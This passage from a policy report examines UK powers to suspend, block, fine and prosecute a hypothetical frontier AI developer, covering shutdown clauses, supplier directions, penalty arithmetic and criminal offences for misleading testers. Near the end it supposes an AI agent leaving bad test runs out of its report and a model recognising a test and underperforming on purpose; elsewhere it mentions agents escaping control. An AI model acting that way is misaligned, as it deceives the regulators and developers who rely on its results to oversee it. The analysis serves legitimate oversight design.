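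These orders matter most when the provider is abroad and ignores British officials. If D refused to suspend its model, a court could order app stores to remove D's app and payment firms to stop processing British subscriptions. A testing statute would also have to cover cloud companies, which rent out the computers that many models run on, and the websites where developers share model weights.

A block would stop most ordinary customers but few determined attackers. Someone in Britain could use a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, and the order would not affect an attacker overseas. However, D would lose its British revenue, so a block could still put effective pressure on it.

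### Directions to stop using a supplier

Ministers have been seeking a different power, over the customers of technology suppliers. On 24 August 2026 the government published amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order organisations in critical sectors to stop using a supplier. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that the sectors include health, energy, water, transport and data centres. Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister, said the powers "mean we can act before a threat materialises".

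The minister can give a direction only if they consider that using the supplier's products creates or could create a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate, according to UK Parliament's list of the amendments. The direction can ban new installations, or require the customer to remove, disable or modify products it already has. The supplier can be based anywhere. Ministers could also set up a scheme requiring organisations to refer certain planned purchases to them before going ahead.

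The precedent for withdrawing an AI model already in use is the removal of equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from British 5G networks. Ministers announced in July 2020 that operators must remove the equipment by the end of 2027. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers the legal power to require this, and they served the formal orders on 35 operators in October 2022.

The new version allows more secrecy. Martin explains that ministers would not have to publicly designate the supplier as a risk or send it a copy of the order. They could also forbid the customer to reveal that the order existed. They would normally have to consult the supplier first and publish a notice naming the customer, but they could skip the consultation or withhold details on national security grounds. An annual report to Parliament would give the number of orders and the kinds of services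 affected.

Lloyd's amendments were aimed at suppliers with ties to hostile states, but their wording does not require any such tie. A minister could use them against a model that had started to sabotage its users' systems, even if the model came from a friendly country. This might be the quickest way to protect hospitals and power stations, but the supplier could still sell the model to everyone else.

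Some secrecy is justified, because publishing an order that described an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Hiding the model's name is much harder to defend. A hospital that had received no order might go on using the model, and D might not learn that it had something to fix. If ministers used these directions for dangerous models, they should normally name the model and version and withhold only the technical details.

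Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that by early September ministers were also considering a power to limit access to AI systems that could seriously endanger national security. Such a power could apply to the model itself, unlike supplier directions.

### The proposed emergency shutdown power

The plan for an AI "kill switch" began in the Commons, where the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause that would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency. The clause, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), had the support of 11 other MPs, including Labour members, Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru. MPs did not vote on it when they debated the bill on 16 June.

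Lord Clement-Jones and two other peers then proposed a revised version in the Lords, with backing from the campaign group ControlAI (TechRadar, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). He called the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer system, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defines such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The clause covers criminals' use of AI as well as agents that escape control, so it is wider in this respect than the AI agent clause.

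The power is narrower in another respect. A model that gave a terrorist instructions for making a pathogen would not trigger it, however many lives were at risk, unless a computer system was also compromised. Lord Clement-Jones's separate clause on AISI would have suited model testing better, because a test result could have been enough to trigger it, without an intrusion. The clause would have let AISI require a developer to suspend or restrict a frontier system that failed its safety standards, if the system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services.

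The shutdown clause's best provisions require preparation. Data centres and AI providers would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting. Sobel's version put these duties only on data centres. The peers were right to add AI providers, because a developer can usually switch off a single model, whereas closing a data centre could also cut off a hospital's records and a bank's payments.

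The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. An operator could ask the High Court to cancel the government's action or award compensation. In UK Parliament's current text of the clause, this right applies when officials act against suspected non-compliance but does not expressly cover the original shutdown order, which is a strange omission.

The government did not adopt the clause. In October it responded with a plan for handling incidents. Narayan said that when AI agents caused serious harm, the government must be able to find out what had gone wrong, contain the risks and support those affected, and that officials were working on this with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. Such a plan helps officials decide whom to contact, but does not oblige a developer to switch anything off.

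The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to health services or electricity. In an extreme case, ministers could probably use these regulations to order a shutdown in Britain. But they could make them only once an emergency had begun or was imminent, and the regulations could not make up for months without exercises or a tested off switch. They would also do little about a model running in California. The preparation that the peers' proposal requires is therefore a stronger argument for it than the power itself.

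### How Washington withdrew two Anthropic models

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw Fable and Mythos, its two most advanced models. Both returned on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Conner's account of the American testing framework.

Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department can require an individual company to get a licence, with immediate effect and without public consultation. A company that sells a model over the internet cannot easily confirm every user's nationality, which may explain why an export rule took the models offline altogether.

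No British regulator could have acted against a frontier model in three days. Acting so quickly also reduced disruption, because few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5 so soon after its launch. The same order a year later might have stopped software from working in thousands of businesses. This is a reason for officials who have good evidence to act early rather than wait until they are certain.

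The reasons for the withdrawal were much less satisfactory. According to CEPS, the government cited a claimed bypass, but AISI had reportedly found ways round both models' safeguards before launch. A bypass might justify a withdrawal if it reliably produced working attacks on power stations, but not if it only produced rude jokes. Outsiders cannot judge whether the order was proportionate, or whether 19 days was the right length, without knowing what the bypass allowed and how easily others could repeat it.

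The episode also left British users dependent on a decision in which their government had no formal role. The government is also becoming a heavy user of frontier AI. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 software weaknesses across 18 departments, and announced an urgent extension of the work. If a foreign order removed the model halfway through such a project, departments could be left with known weaknesses that they could not quickly fix.

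A British power should therefore be as fast as the American one but more open. The testing body could suspend a model at once, give D its reasons the same day and publish a summary within a week. The order would expire after 14 days unless officials renewed it. Officials would also have to consider whether hospitals and other essential services could keep a restricted version during the suspension. These terms would not protect British users from an order made in Washington, so organisations that rely on one American model would still need a tested alternative.

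### Developer D's model on its own servers

Suppose D's model has been on sale for four months when AISI finds a way to make it write working attacks on the controls of water treatment plants. If the model runs on D's servers, D can block the method within hours, switch off the tools that let the model run its own code, or send risky requests to a weaker model just as quickly.

The testing body should begin with whichever of these steps would work. It could repeat its attack after each repair, and if eight out of ten attempts still succeeded, it could suspend the model for British customers. D could offer them its previous model instead, if the same method did not work on it. Because D could later restore the new model with few lasting effects, it is reasonable to suspend a hosted model on less evidence than would be needed to withdraw it permanently.

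A suspension limited to Britain would not stop a criminal abroad from using the model, so D would have to repair or suspend it everywhere. British officials could ask D to do so, and could share their results with the US government, which has shown that it can compel an American developer to act.

### The same model inside hospital software

Suppose a British company has built D's model into software that picks out urgent X-rays for a doctor to see first. The software sends the model only X-rays and fixed instructions, so hospital staff cannot ask the model for help attacking a water plant. The danger that justified suspending public access therefore hardly arises.

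Withdrawing a model overnight could do more harm than leaving it in place. Suppose a hospital takes 400 X-rays a day and uses software built on the model to pick out the 20 that are urgent. Without it, doctors might have to read the X-rays in order of arrival, and a patient with a collapsed lung could wait for hours. The testing body could let the hospital keep a locked version of the model for 60 days while the software company switched to another. The company would have to check the replacement on real X-rays before anyone relied on it.

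If the model had started to miss collapsed lungs after an update, the hospital would need to stop using the software immediately. Software intended for diagnosis usually counts as a medical device, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can restrict its supply to protect patients. The agency knows about X-rays and the testing body knows about the model, so each should consult the other before ordering a withdrawal, except in an emergency. D should also keep an up-to-date list of the essential services that use its models, because officials who have to compile one during a crisis will probably miss someone.

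### The same model as published weights

If D has published the weights, neither D nor the government can switch the model off. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more models this way, and that such models are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards.

The testing body could order D to remove the files from its website and ask a court to make file-sharing sites do the same. This would slow down new users, but a site that searched only for the original's digital fingerprint would miss every retrained copy. D could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to install it.

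A supplier direction could still make British power companies and hospitals stop using the weights. That would help if the model was unreliable or contained a hidden weakness. It would not help against the attack on water plants, because the criminals would ignore the order and the hospitals pose no threat to the plants. Officials would do better to tell the water companies privately which controls the model can attack and help them repair those first.

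## Civil penalties

If Developer D ignores an access notice or launches during a standstill, the usual British sanction would be a civil penalty, which is a fine that a regulator imposes without a prosecution or court judgment. Parliament normally sets the maximum, and the regulator chooses the amount.

### Maximum fines in Britain

Under Schedule 13 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can fine the provider of a regulated service up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can charge part of this as a daily penalty, but the fixed and daily amounts together cannot exceed this limit. For anyone other than the provider, such as a cloud company that ignores a notice about someone else's service, the limit is £18 million, whatever the company's size.

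Section 86 of the DMCC Act lets the CMA fine a firm up to 10% of its group's worldwide turnover. For some breaches, the CMA can add up to 5% of daily turnover for each day the breach continues. A fine for breaking a conduct requirement must be a single fixed amount, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Fines and Penalties Summary Table*, so D would face daily penalties only if it then ignored an enforcement order.

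The maximum penalty for failing to answer a CMA information notice is much lower, at 1% of worldwide turnover plus 5% of daily turnover for each day the failure continues. D's turnover is about £55 million a day, so its daily limit would be about £2.7 million. These limits are still far higher than the CMA's previous ones. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* extended the same formula to investigations under older competition law, where the CMA had fined BMW's parent £30,000 plus £15,000 a day.

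The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add further maximum penalties, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The original text from UK Parliament sets the maximum at the greater of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches, and the greater of £10 million or 2% for lesser ones. Ignoring an information notice counts as a serious breach.

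Ministers could set higher fines in later regulations, up to the greater of £17 million and 10% of worldwide turnover, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). Smith warns that "politicians could then apply sanctions" under the AI agent clause, whereas the bill's general scheme has regulators apply them. Any regulations that create fines must provide for appeals. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the bill also allows daily penalties of £50,000 in some circumstances, an amount D takes in about every 80 seconds.

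### Which turnover counts

Which revenue a regulator counts can affect the maximum fine more than the percentage does. Ofcom counts only revenue that is "referable to relevant parts of a regulated service", anywhere in the world, according to CMS's *Online Safety Act*. If D earned £5 billion of its £20 billion from the relevant product, its maximum fine would be £500 million instead of £2 billion. If D used a model only internally, the model would have no revenue of its own and the maximum could fall to £18 million. The DMCC Act avoids this problem by counting the whole group's turnover.

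The cyber bill refers to turnover inside and outside the UK, but the government's policy paper *Enforcement* (2025) says ministers intend to limit the figure to a level proportionate to the regulated services a company provides to the UK. If only £1 billion of British sales counted, D's maximum fine for a serious breach would drop from £800 million to £40 million. The paper adds that the turnover of other group companies may count in some cases, for example if a parent company influenced the decision that led to the breach.

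A young company may not yet have annual accounts. Under the OSA, Ofcom can estimate its revenue for the first accounting period, and if a company disputes the figure, Ofcom's prevails. A testing statute should copy both rules, because a developer's sales can multiply within a year.

### The financial regulators' five steps

FSMA sets no maximum penalty. The financial regulators can impose any amount they consider appropriate, but they publish the method they use to calculate it. The Financial Conduct Authority's method for firms has five steps, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's is similar.

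1. The regulator works out what the firm gained from the breach and takes that sum away.
2. It takes a percentage of the firm's revenue from the relevant business area, from 0% for the least serious breaches to 20% for the worst. If the breach lasted less than a year, it counts 12 months' revenue.
3. It raises or lowers the second figure for the firm's conduct, such as a poor record or a prompt confession.
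4. It raises the figure again if the result is too small to deter the firm or others.
5. It takes 30% off for an early settlement, but gives no discount on the gain from the first step.

Suppose D gained £300 million by launching a month early, and had earned £4 billion from frontier models over the previous year. For a serious breach, the regulator might start with 15% of that revenue, or £600 million, and raise it by 10% to £660 million because D had ignored a warning. An early settlement would reduce this to £462 million. The regulator would then add the £300 million gain, so D would pay £762 million.

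### Fines on frontier developers in the EU and the United States

The EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover, or £600 million for D, whether a developer breaks its safety duties, misleads the European Commission or refuses it access to a model.

The American state laws are much milder. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states the attorney general has to sue to collect. D earns $1 million in about 20 minutes, so the publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry it more than the fine. These laws also require less than a testing statute would, since neither makes a developer give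 officials access to a model before release.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. A fine therefore deters it only if

*p × F > G*

where *p* is the chance that the company has to pay, *F* is the size of the fine and *G* is the gain from the breach. Assume that launching a month early is worth £300 million to D. A £2 billion fine deters D only if the chance of paying it is above 15%, because 15% of £2 billion is £300 million.

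The table applies the same calculation to each maximum. For the OSA, it assumes that all of D's revenue counts.

| Law | Maximum for D | Chance needed to deter D |
|---|---|---|
| OSA | £2 billion | Above 15% |
| DMCC Act, breach of a conduct requirement | £2 billion | Above 15% |
| Cyber bill, serious breach | £800 million | Above 37.5% |
| EU AI Act | £600 million | Above 50% |
| Cyber bill, lesser breach | £400 million | Above 75% |
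| DMCC Act, unanswered information notice for 30 days | About £282 million | Cannot deter |
| SB 53, one violation | Under £1 million | Cannot deter |
| RAISE Act, first violation | Under £1 million | Cannot deter |

The £282 million consists of £200 million, which is 1% of D's turnover, and 30 daily penalties of about £2.74 million. Even if D were certain to pay, it would be £18 million better off. The total would exceed £300 million only if the daily penalties ran for at least 37 days.

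The low ceiling makes more sense in competition law, where the CMA can still fine a firm up to 10% for the underlying offence. The main purpose of a model-testing law is to let officials see the evidence, and a developer with a dangerous model might accept a 1% fine to keep them away from it. A testing statute should therefore have the same ceiling for refusing information or access as for launching too early. The cyber bill already does this for information notices. *Enforcement* explains that failing to answer one can seriously frustrate a regulator's work.

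The same paper gives an example of a maximum fine that was too small. The cyber rules that the bill would amend cap fines at £17 million, which ministers found can be less than the cost of complying for many larger companies.

The results also depend on the assumed gain. If the extra month were worth only £100 million, the £282 million penalty would deter D whenever the chance of paying was above about 35%. If it were worth £1 billion because D would beat a competitor to a large market, even a £2 billion fine would deter D only if the chance of paying was above 50%. Officials will rarely know the true figure, and D has an incentive to understate it.

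### What the calculation leaves out

The chance of a fine varies greatly between breaches. Everyone would notice if D launched a model without giving testers access, so the main doubt would be whether officials were willing to fine a large American company. But outsiders might never learn that D had left an incident out of its logs. If the chance of discovery was 5% and D gained £300 million by hiding the incident, the fine would have to exceed £6 billion, or 30% of D's turnover, to deter it. Parliament would not approve such a high maximum, so inspections and protection for whistleblowers would do more good than a higher fine.

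Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. A fine of £400 million, a fifth of D's OSA maximum, would deter D only if the chance of paying it was above 75%. Delay weakens deterrence further. If D expected to pay the full £2 billion in two years and could earn 10% a year on the money until then, the fine would cost it about £1.65 billion in today's money, and the chance of paying needed to deter it would rise from 15% to 18%.

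Taking away the gain as well as imposing a penalty, as the financial regulators do, deters breaches much more strongly. If D had to give up its £300 million gain and pay the £282 million penalty, it would lose £582 million, and the chance of being caught needed to deter it would be about 52%. Taking the gain alone would never be enough, because D would keep the money whenever it was not caught.

Reputational damage can make a weak fine a stronger deterrent. If a public finding against D would cost it £500 million in lost contracts, even the £282 million penalty would deter it if the chance of being caught were above about 38%. Banks and hospitals might well avoid a supplier that had evaded a safety test. Ordinary users might not care, and some would be pleased to get the model early.

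The government could also use its position as a customer to add pressure. The Procurement Act 2023 lets public bodies exclude suppliers for professional misconduct, and a testing statute could make a serious breach a separate ground for exclusion. The threat would be credible only if departments had an alternative supplier. If they all relied on D's model to find flaws in their software, excluding D would hurt them too.

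Loss-making developers are harder to deter. A company with no profit can still be fined on its turnover, but under the OSA formula a start-up with sales of £100 million could be fined at most £18 million. Its investors might value it at several billion pounds, and launching before a competitor could add far more than £18 million to that value. Fines deter a company about to run out of cash even less, because it cannot pay them once bankrupt.

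Fines may not deter a state-backed developer, because its government could reimburse them or might want the model released for military or diplomatic reasons. A larger fine would then make little difference, so officials would need the power to hold the release or block the product.

Many companies are less cynical than this calculation implies. Lawyers and compliance staff at a large firm will often insist on obeying a clear duty even if nobody is likely to enforce it, and executives may fear personal liability. A high maximum fine could also deter careful companies from launching in Britain. D's £2 billion maximum would equal two years of its British sales if those were £1 billion a year. If D thought it might owe that much for an honest mistake, it could reasonably decide to launch elsewhere. The law therefore needs to distinguish deliberate breaches from mistakes and make the likely fine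 predictable.

### Proof and penalty guidance

A regulator normally has to prove a breach to the civil standard, which means showing that it more likely than not happened. This is a much lower standard than criminal prosecutors have to meet, which is proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Suppose D's released model has a different digital fingerprint from the version that officials tested. D says it only compressed the files, but its version history has a gap and the released model is noticeably better at hacking. The testing body could not be certain that D had retrained the model, but it could still fine D if it concluded, after hearing D's explanation, that retraining was the more likely cause.

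D would get a chance to respond before being penalised. Under the OSA, Ofcom sends a provisional notice and considers the company's response before it decides. The final penalty normally cannot exceed the amount in that notice, so Ofcom has an incentive to propose a high figure. The process in the cyber bill is similar. A regulator can propose a penalty only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a company has failed in its duties, and it must then consider the company's reply.

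Guidance largely determines the size of fines below the maximum. Ofcom and the CMA must each publish a penalty policy. An OSA fine must be appropriate and proportionate, and Ofcom must consider the effects of the failure and any steps the company took to put it right. The cyber bill adds the company's previous record to these factors.

A testing body's guidance could be more specific. It might set the starting point at half the maximum penalty for deliberately launching a model without giving the body access, and at a tenth of that amount for an incident report sent late but voluntarily. For D, these would be £1 billion and £100 million. The first would deter D if the chance of paying it was above 30%, and the second would give D a reason to report a mistake.

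### Settlement discounts

When a company settles, it accepts the regulator's findings in return for a smaller fine, and the regulator avoids a long dispute. The Financial Conduct Authority offers a 30% discount, and the Prudential Regulation Authority offers up to 50% to firms that give a full account and make admissions early. Ofcom also gives discounts for settling.

These discounts weaken deterrence. If D knew it could get 30% off a £2 billion fine, it would expect to pay £1.4 billion, and the chance of being fined needed to deter it would rise from 15% to about 21%. The discount is worth offering when evidence is hard to find, since D's cooperation may reveal how an agent escaped or who changed a model. It is harder to justify when D has publicly launched a model in defiance of a standstill, because the testing body already has its proof. A testing statute could reserve the largest discounts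 for companies that report their own breaches.

### Collecting the money

If a company does not pay an OSA fine, Ofcom can ask the county court or the High Court in England and Wales to treat the fine as a debt owed under a court order. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own procedures. Court officers could then seize goods from D's London office, such as laptops and furniture, but these would cover little of a £2 billion fine.

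The money that British customers and banks owe D would be more useful. If a British bank owed D £40 million for the last quarter, a court could order the bank to pay the regulator instead. This would not work with customers who pay D's American parent by card in advance. The OSA also lets Ofcom make several companies in a group liable for the same penalty, which helps if one of them has property in Britain.

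A developer with no British assets could probably ignore the fine. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, and the uniform law on foreign judgments that most states have adopted excludes fines. According to UK Parliament's explanatory notes, regulations under the cyber bill could require foreign companies to appoint a representative in the UK. Officials could then send a penalty notice to the representative, but the representative might not have the money to pay it.

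Parliament could instead require a foreign developer to provide a guarantee from a London bank before it sells a frontier model in Britain. If the developer left a final penalty unpaid, the bank would have to pay it, up to the guaranteed amount. For a developer that would gain up to £300 million from an early launch, a guarantee of that amount would cost £3 million a year at a fee of 1%. A start-up might be unable to get a guarantee that large, so the amount should depend on the developer's turnover.

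To collect the rest of the fine, the testing body would need some other way to put pressure on D. If it could ask a court to order payment firms to stop serving D, as Ofcom can, D would have to choose between paying the fine and losing its British subscriptions.

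## Criminal offences and personal liability

The company pays a civil penalty, so an executive who decided to hide a test result may lose nothing. Criminal law can punish that executive personally, including with a prison sentence, which the company cannot take on for them. Statutes governing British regulators already make it a crime to lie to officials or destroy evidence, but prosecutions are rare.

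### Five kinds of offence

| Conduct | What prosecutors must prove about the accused's state of mind | Example in British law | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to comply with a notice | Nothing | OSA, section 109(1) | Two years |
| Giving false information | The accused knew it was false or was reckless about it | FSMA, section 177(4) | Two years |
| Destroying or hiding evidence | The accused at least suspected that an investigation was likely and the document relevant | FSMA, section 177(3) | Two years |
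| Obstructing an inspector | The accused meant to obstruct | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, section 33 | Less than a year |
| Defying an order to stop | Nothing | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, section 33 | Two years |

A company cannot go to prison, so it faces a fine instead, usually with no upper limit.

British statutes differ in how they punish failure to answer a notice. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the failure is a crime even if it was unintentional. The company has a defence if it could not reasonably have met the deadline and has since taken all reasonable steps to comply. Only the provider of the online service can commit this offence, so a cloud company does not commit it by ignoring a notice about someone else's service. Under FSMA, the regulator reports the failure to a court, which can punish the company and its directors as if they were in contempt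 of court, unless they had a reasonable excuse. Under the Enterprise Act, the failure is punished with civil fines, and the two-year sentence is reserved for people who lie or destroy documents.

The Enterprise Act's approach would suit model testing best. If a developer sent 10,000 run records two days late, a criminal conviction would be excessive, and a civil fine would be quicker to impose.

A person gives false information recklessly if they realise the answer might be wrong and unreasonably send it anyway. The offence in section 177 of FSMA covers false answers to formal demands, including information notices. The offence in section 398 covers other false information that a firm gives the financial regulators under a legal requirement, and carries only a fine.

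The OSA protects evidence less well than FSMA does. Its offence covers only information that a notice already requires, and prosecutors must prove that the accused meant to keep it from Ofcom. If one of D's agents escapes and an engineer deletes the logs before the notice arrives, the engineer has committed no offence under section 109. A rule like FSMA's would probably apply, because anyone would expect an investigation after the escape. However, the OSA does cover giving Ofcom a file encrypted so that it cannot read it, which FSMA does not mention.

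Sections 111 and 112 of the OSA create further offences relating to Ofcom's audits and interviews, and section 113 sets the sentences. Ignoring one of Ofcom's final decisions is a crime only if the decision concerns certain duties to protect children. Criminal liability for breaching a safety inspector's prohibition notice is much wider. Anyone who keeps a banned machine running commits an offence, even if they sincerely believe it is safe. An order to hold or suspend a model would need the same rule, since D would nearly always say it disagreed with the testers.

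### Three ways to reach an individual

Under section 103 of the OSA, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to ensure that it answers a notice properly. If the company then commits an offence under section 109, a named manager who did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty of an offence under section 110. Managers have a defence if they did not know that the company had named them. D might name its head of model evaluation, who would have good reason to check the answers before D sent them.

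Under an older method, any director or officer, whether or not the company has named them, is also guilty if the company commits an offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. Consent means they knew and agreed, connivance means they knew and let it happen, and neglect means they failed to do something their job required. The security executive Bassill notes that Parliament has used this formula for 50 years. He lists the Bribery Act 2010 among his examples, but that Act leaves out neglect, so a bribery prosecutor has to prove more than a health and safety prosecutor does.

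The financial sector's senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, relies mainly on regulators' powers rather than criminal law. Regulators approve senior managers before they start, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over serious failures in the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

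This regime could work for frontier developers without a full licensing system. Parliament could require D to name in advance the executive responsible for access to models, incident reports and the security of the weights, so that after an incident that executive could not claim it had been a colleague's job.

### When a manager's crime becomes the company's

For most of the last century, prosecutors could convict a company of a crime requiring intent or knowledge only if the guilty person was its "directing mind and will", which usually meant a director. This made larger companies harder to convict. In 1971, for example, Tesco escaped conviction over a misleading price because the manager at fault ran only one of its hundreds of shops.

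Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes such as fraud in 2023. Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has made a company guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, as Osborne Clarke explains. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that whether someone is a senior manager depends on their function, not their title. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant part in decisions about a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or who actually manages them.

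If the executive who ran D's frontier model division told staff to lie to the testing body, D would be guilty along with the executive. If the leader of a team of six engineers did the same without telling anyone more senior, D would probably not be guilty of lying, because the team leader is too junior.

A company might escape conviction if the relevant knowledge is split between two people. Suppose an engineer knows that the records are incomplete, but the executive who signs the covering letter does not. English courts generally will not combine the two people's states of mind to establish the company's guilt. A testing statute could address this by requiring a senior manager to certify each answer after reasonable enquiries, and by making it an offence to sign without making any.

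The company's place of incorporation does not matter, according to SMB's *Taxi for "directing mind and will"! A suitable vehicle has arrived* (2026), which also warns that the test is harder to apply than claimed. According to Osborne Clarke, a company can be guilty even if all the conduct took place abroad. This depends on whether the offence itself covers conduct abroad, so a testing statute should expressly cover false answers written outside the UK, for example in California.

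### Deleted messages and other prosecutions

The best-known British prosecution for destroying evidence sought by a regulator failed. Konstantin Vishnyak, a former VTB Capital banker, deleted WhatsApp from his phone in September 2018 while under investigation for suspected insider dealing. The Financial Conduct Authority had already required him to hand over the phone, according to the FCA's *Konstantin Vishnyak appears at court for destruction of documents offence* (2019). Prosecutors said he deleted the app "under the noses of the police".

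Vishnyak did not deny deleting the messages. According to Bloomberg's *Russian Banker Who Deleted Texts Found Not Guilty by U.K. Jury*, he said he had wanted to hide his contact with a Russian whom British investigators suspected of involvement in a murder, because he feared a "political scandal". His motive mattered because section 177(3) provides a defence for people who can show they did not intend to hide the facts in the documents from the investigator, as Charles Russell Speechlys points out. The jury acquitted him in 2020 after little more than three hours. The regulator had already dropped the insider dealing case.

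An engineer at D who deleted a chat about an escaped agent could try a similar defence, perhaps by claiming to have deleted it because it also contained rude remarks about a manager. Parliament could remove the defence for anyone whom officials had already told to preserve a particular record, so that the person's reason for deleting it would affect only the sentence.

The first prosecution under section 177(3), which the FCA brought for alleged destruction of documents, came almost 18 years after the offence took effect (Regulation Tomorrow, *First FCA prosecution for alleged destruction of documents*, 2019). Destruction may be more common than the number of prosecutions suggests, because regulators often never learn what they are missing. Regulators may also choose not to prosecute because they can impose civil fines on weaker evidence and a failed trial is embarrassing.

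The data protection regulator prosecuted SCL Elections, the company behind Cambridge Analytica, for ignoring an order to give an American academic the data it held about him. SCL pleaded guilty in January 2019 and a court fined it £15,000. The company had collapsed by then, so the conviction came too late to change its behaviour.

Health and safety prosecutions are much more common, with a few hundred a year, and some individuals go to prison. Eze Kinsley, a property developer in Essex, was sentenced to 30 months in prison after he threatened inspectors and ignored a prohibition notice on a dangerous building site. His case was unusually simple to prove, because inspectors could see people working where the notice had banned work. It would be about as easy to prove that D's model was still running after a suspension, but far harder to prove what an executive knew about a set of test results.

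### A weaker model, selective results and an honest mistake

Suppose a developer gives the testing body a compressed model that is worse at hacking than the version it plans to release. A manager who certifies that the two are the same, knowing that they differ, is plainly giving false information. An engineer who uploads the wrong files by accident does not commit a crime unless they realised the files might be wrong and sent them anyway.

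The case is harder if D opens the connection without certifying anything. The OSA's offence covers false "information", and D could argue that a model is not a statement and so cannot be false. A testing statute should have a separate offence of knowingly or recklessly supplying a model that differs materially from the one in the access notice. The digital fingerprint would show that the files were different, but prosecutors would still need messages or witnesses to prove that somebody knew.

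Suppose D tested its model ten times, saw dangerous behaviour in three runs and reports only the other seven. Every figure it gives is true. FSMA and the Enterprise Act would probably catch this, because they cover "misleading" information as well as false information. The OSA covers only information that is "false in a material respect". A court might still convict, because in 1931 Lord Kylsant, chairman of the Royal Mail shipping company, went to prison over a prospectus whose individual statements were true but whose overall picture was false. Parliament should include the word "misleading" rather than rely on that case.

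D would have an easier defence if the notice required only "representative results". Its scientists might say, perhaps correctly, that the three dangerous runs had used a faulty tool. If the notice required the results of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, the testing body would decide which results to disregard.

The hardest case to prosecute is one in which no person has been dishonest. D might use an AI agent to run its tests and write the report, and the agent might leave out runs that went badly. Or the model under test might recognise that it was being tested and perform below its real ability. If D's staff passed on the results in good faith, none of them would have lied, and an AI model cannot commit a crime. No senior manager would therefore have committed an offence that could be attributed to D.

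D's staff could still be reckless if they had seen the same agent alter results the month before and did not check its work. But liability under section 109 depends on what a person knew "at the time the person provides" the information. If they sent the report on day 4 and discovered the distortion on day 12, staying silent would not make the original answer a crime. A testing statute should require a correction within one working day and punish a deliberate failure to make one. It should also protect developers that correct errors promptly, because otherwise D would have a reason not to look for them.

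### The Lords debate on executives

Parliament considered personal liability when it debated the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In the Commons committee in February 2026, the Liberal Democrat David Chadwick proposed that boards should oversee cyber security and be accountable for it (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 16*). MPs voted against making boards liable (Hinks, 2026, *MPs vote against boardroom cybersecurity legislation*).

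Baroness Morgan of Cotes and Baroness Kidron then tabled a stronger version in the Lords. According to UK Parliament's August list of amendments, regulators could have fined a chief executive, director or manager if an organisation broke its duties through that person's consent, connivance or neglect. Regulators would first have had to give the person a chance to respond. The proposal would have created a civil penalty but no new crime. It set no maximum fine and required only that the amount be "appropriate and proportionate".

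Peers debated personal liability for executives under the cyber security bill in early September. According to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Ludford argued that culture change has to start at the top, and pointed to the financial sector and the EU's NIS2 cyber security directive. Lord Clement-Jones said that highly paid executives should be prepared to take personal responsibility. Baroness Lloyd, the cyber security minister, rejected the idea, saying that the bill already had substantial corporate fines and that later regulations would require boards to oversee cyber security.

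Bassill thinks her answer fails because shareholders pay the fine, often after the executives responsible have left with their bonuses. He expects the promised governance rules to produce little besides paperwork. He is right about who pays, but his claim that personal liability transformed construction and banking rests largely on what he saw at work. Both industries also faced bigger corporate fines and new rules in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from managers' fear of personal liability.

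The proposed emergency shutdown clause would have made it a crime for a data centre or AI provider to fail to prepare for a shutdown order, punishable by up to two years' imprisonment or a fine. The offence required no guilty intent, and the clause gave no defence of reasonable excuse. Since nearly all AI providers are companies, and the clause did not mention their executives, few people would have faced prison.

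### Deterrence, lawyers and extradition

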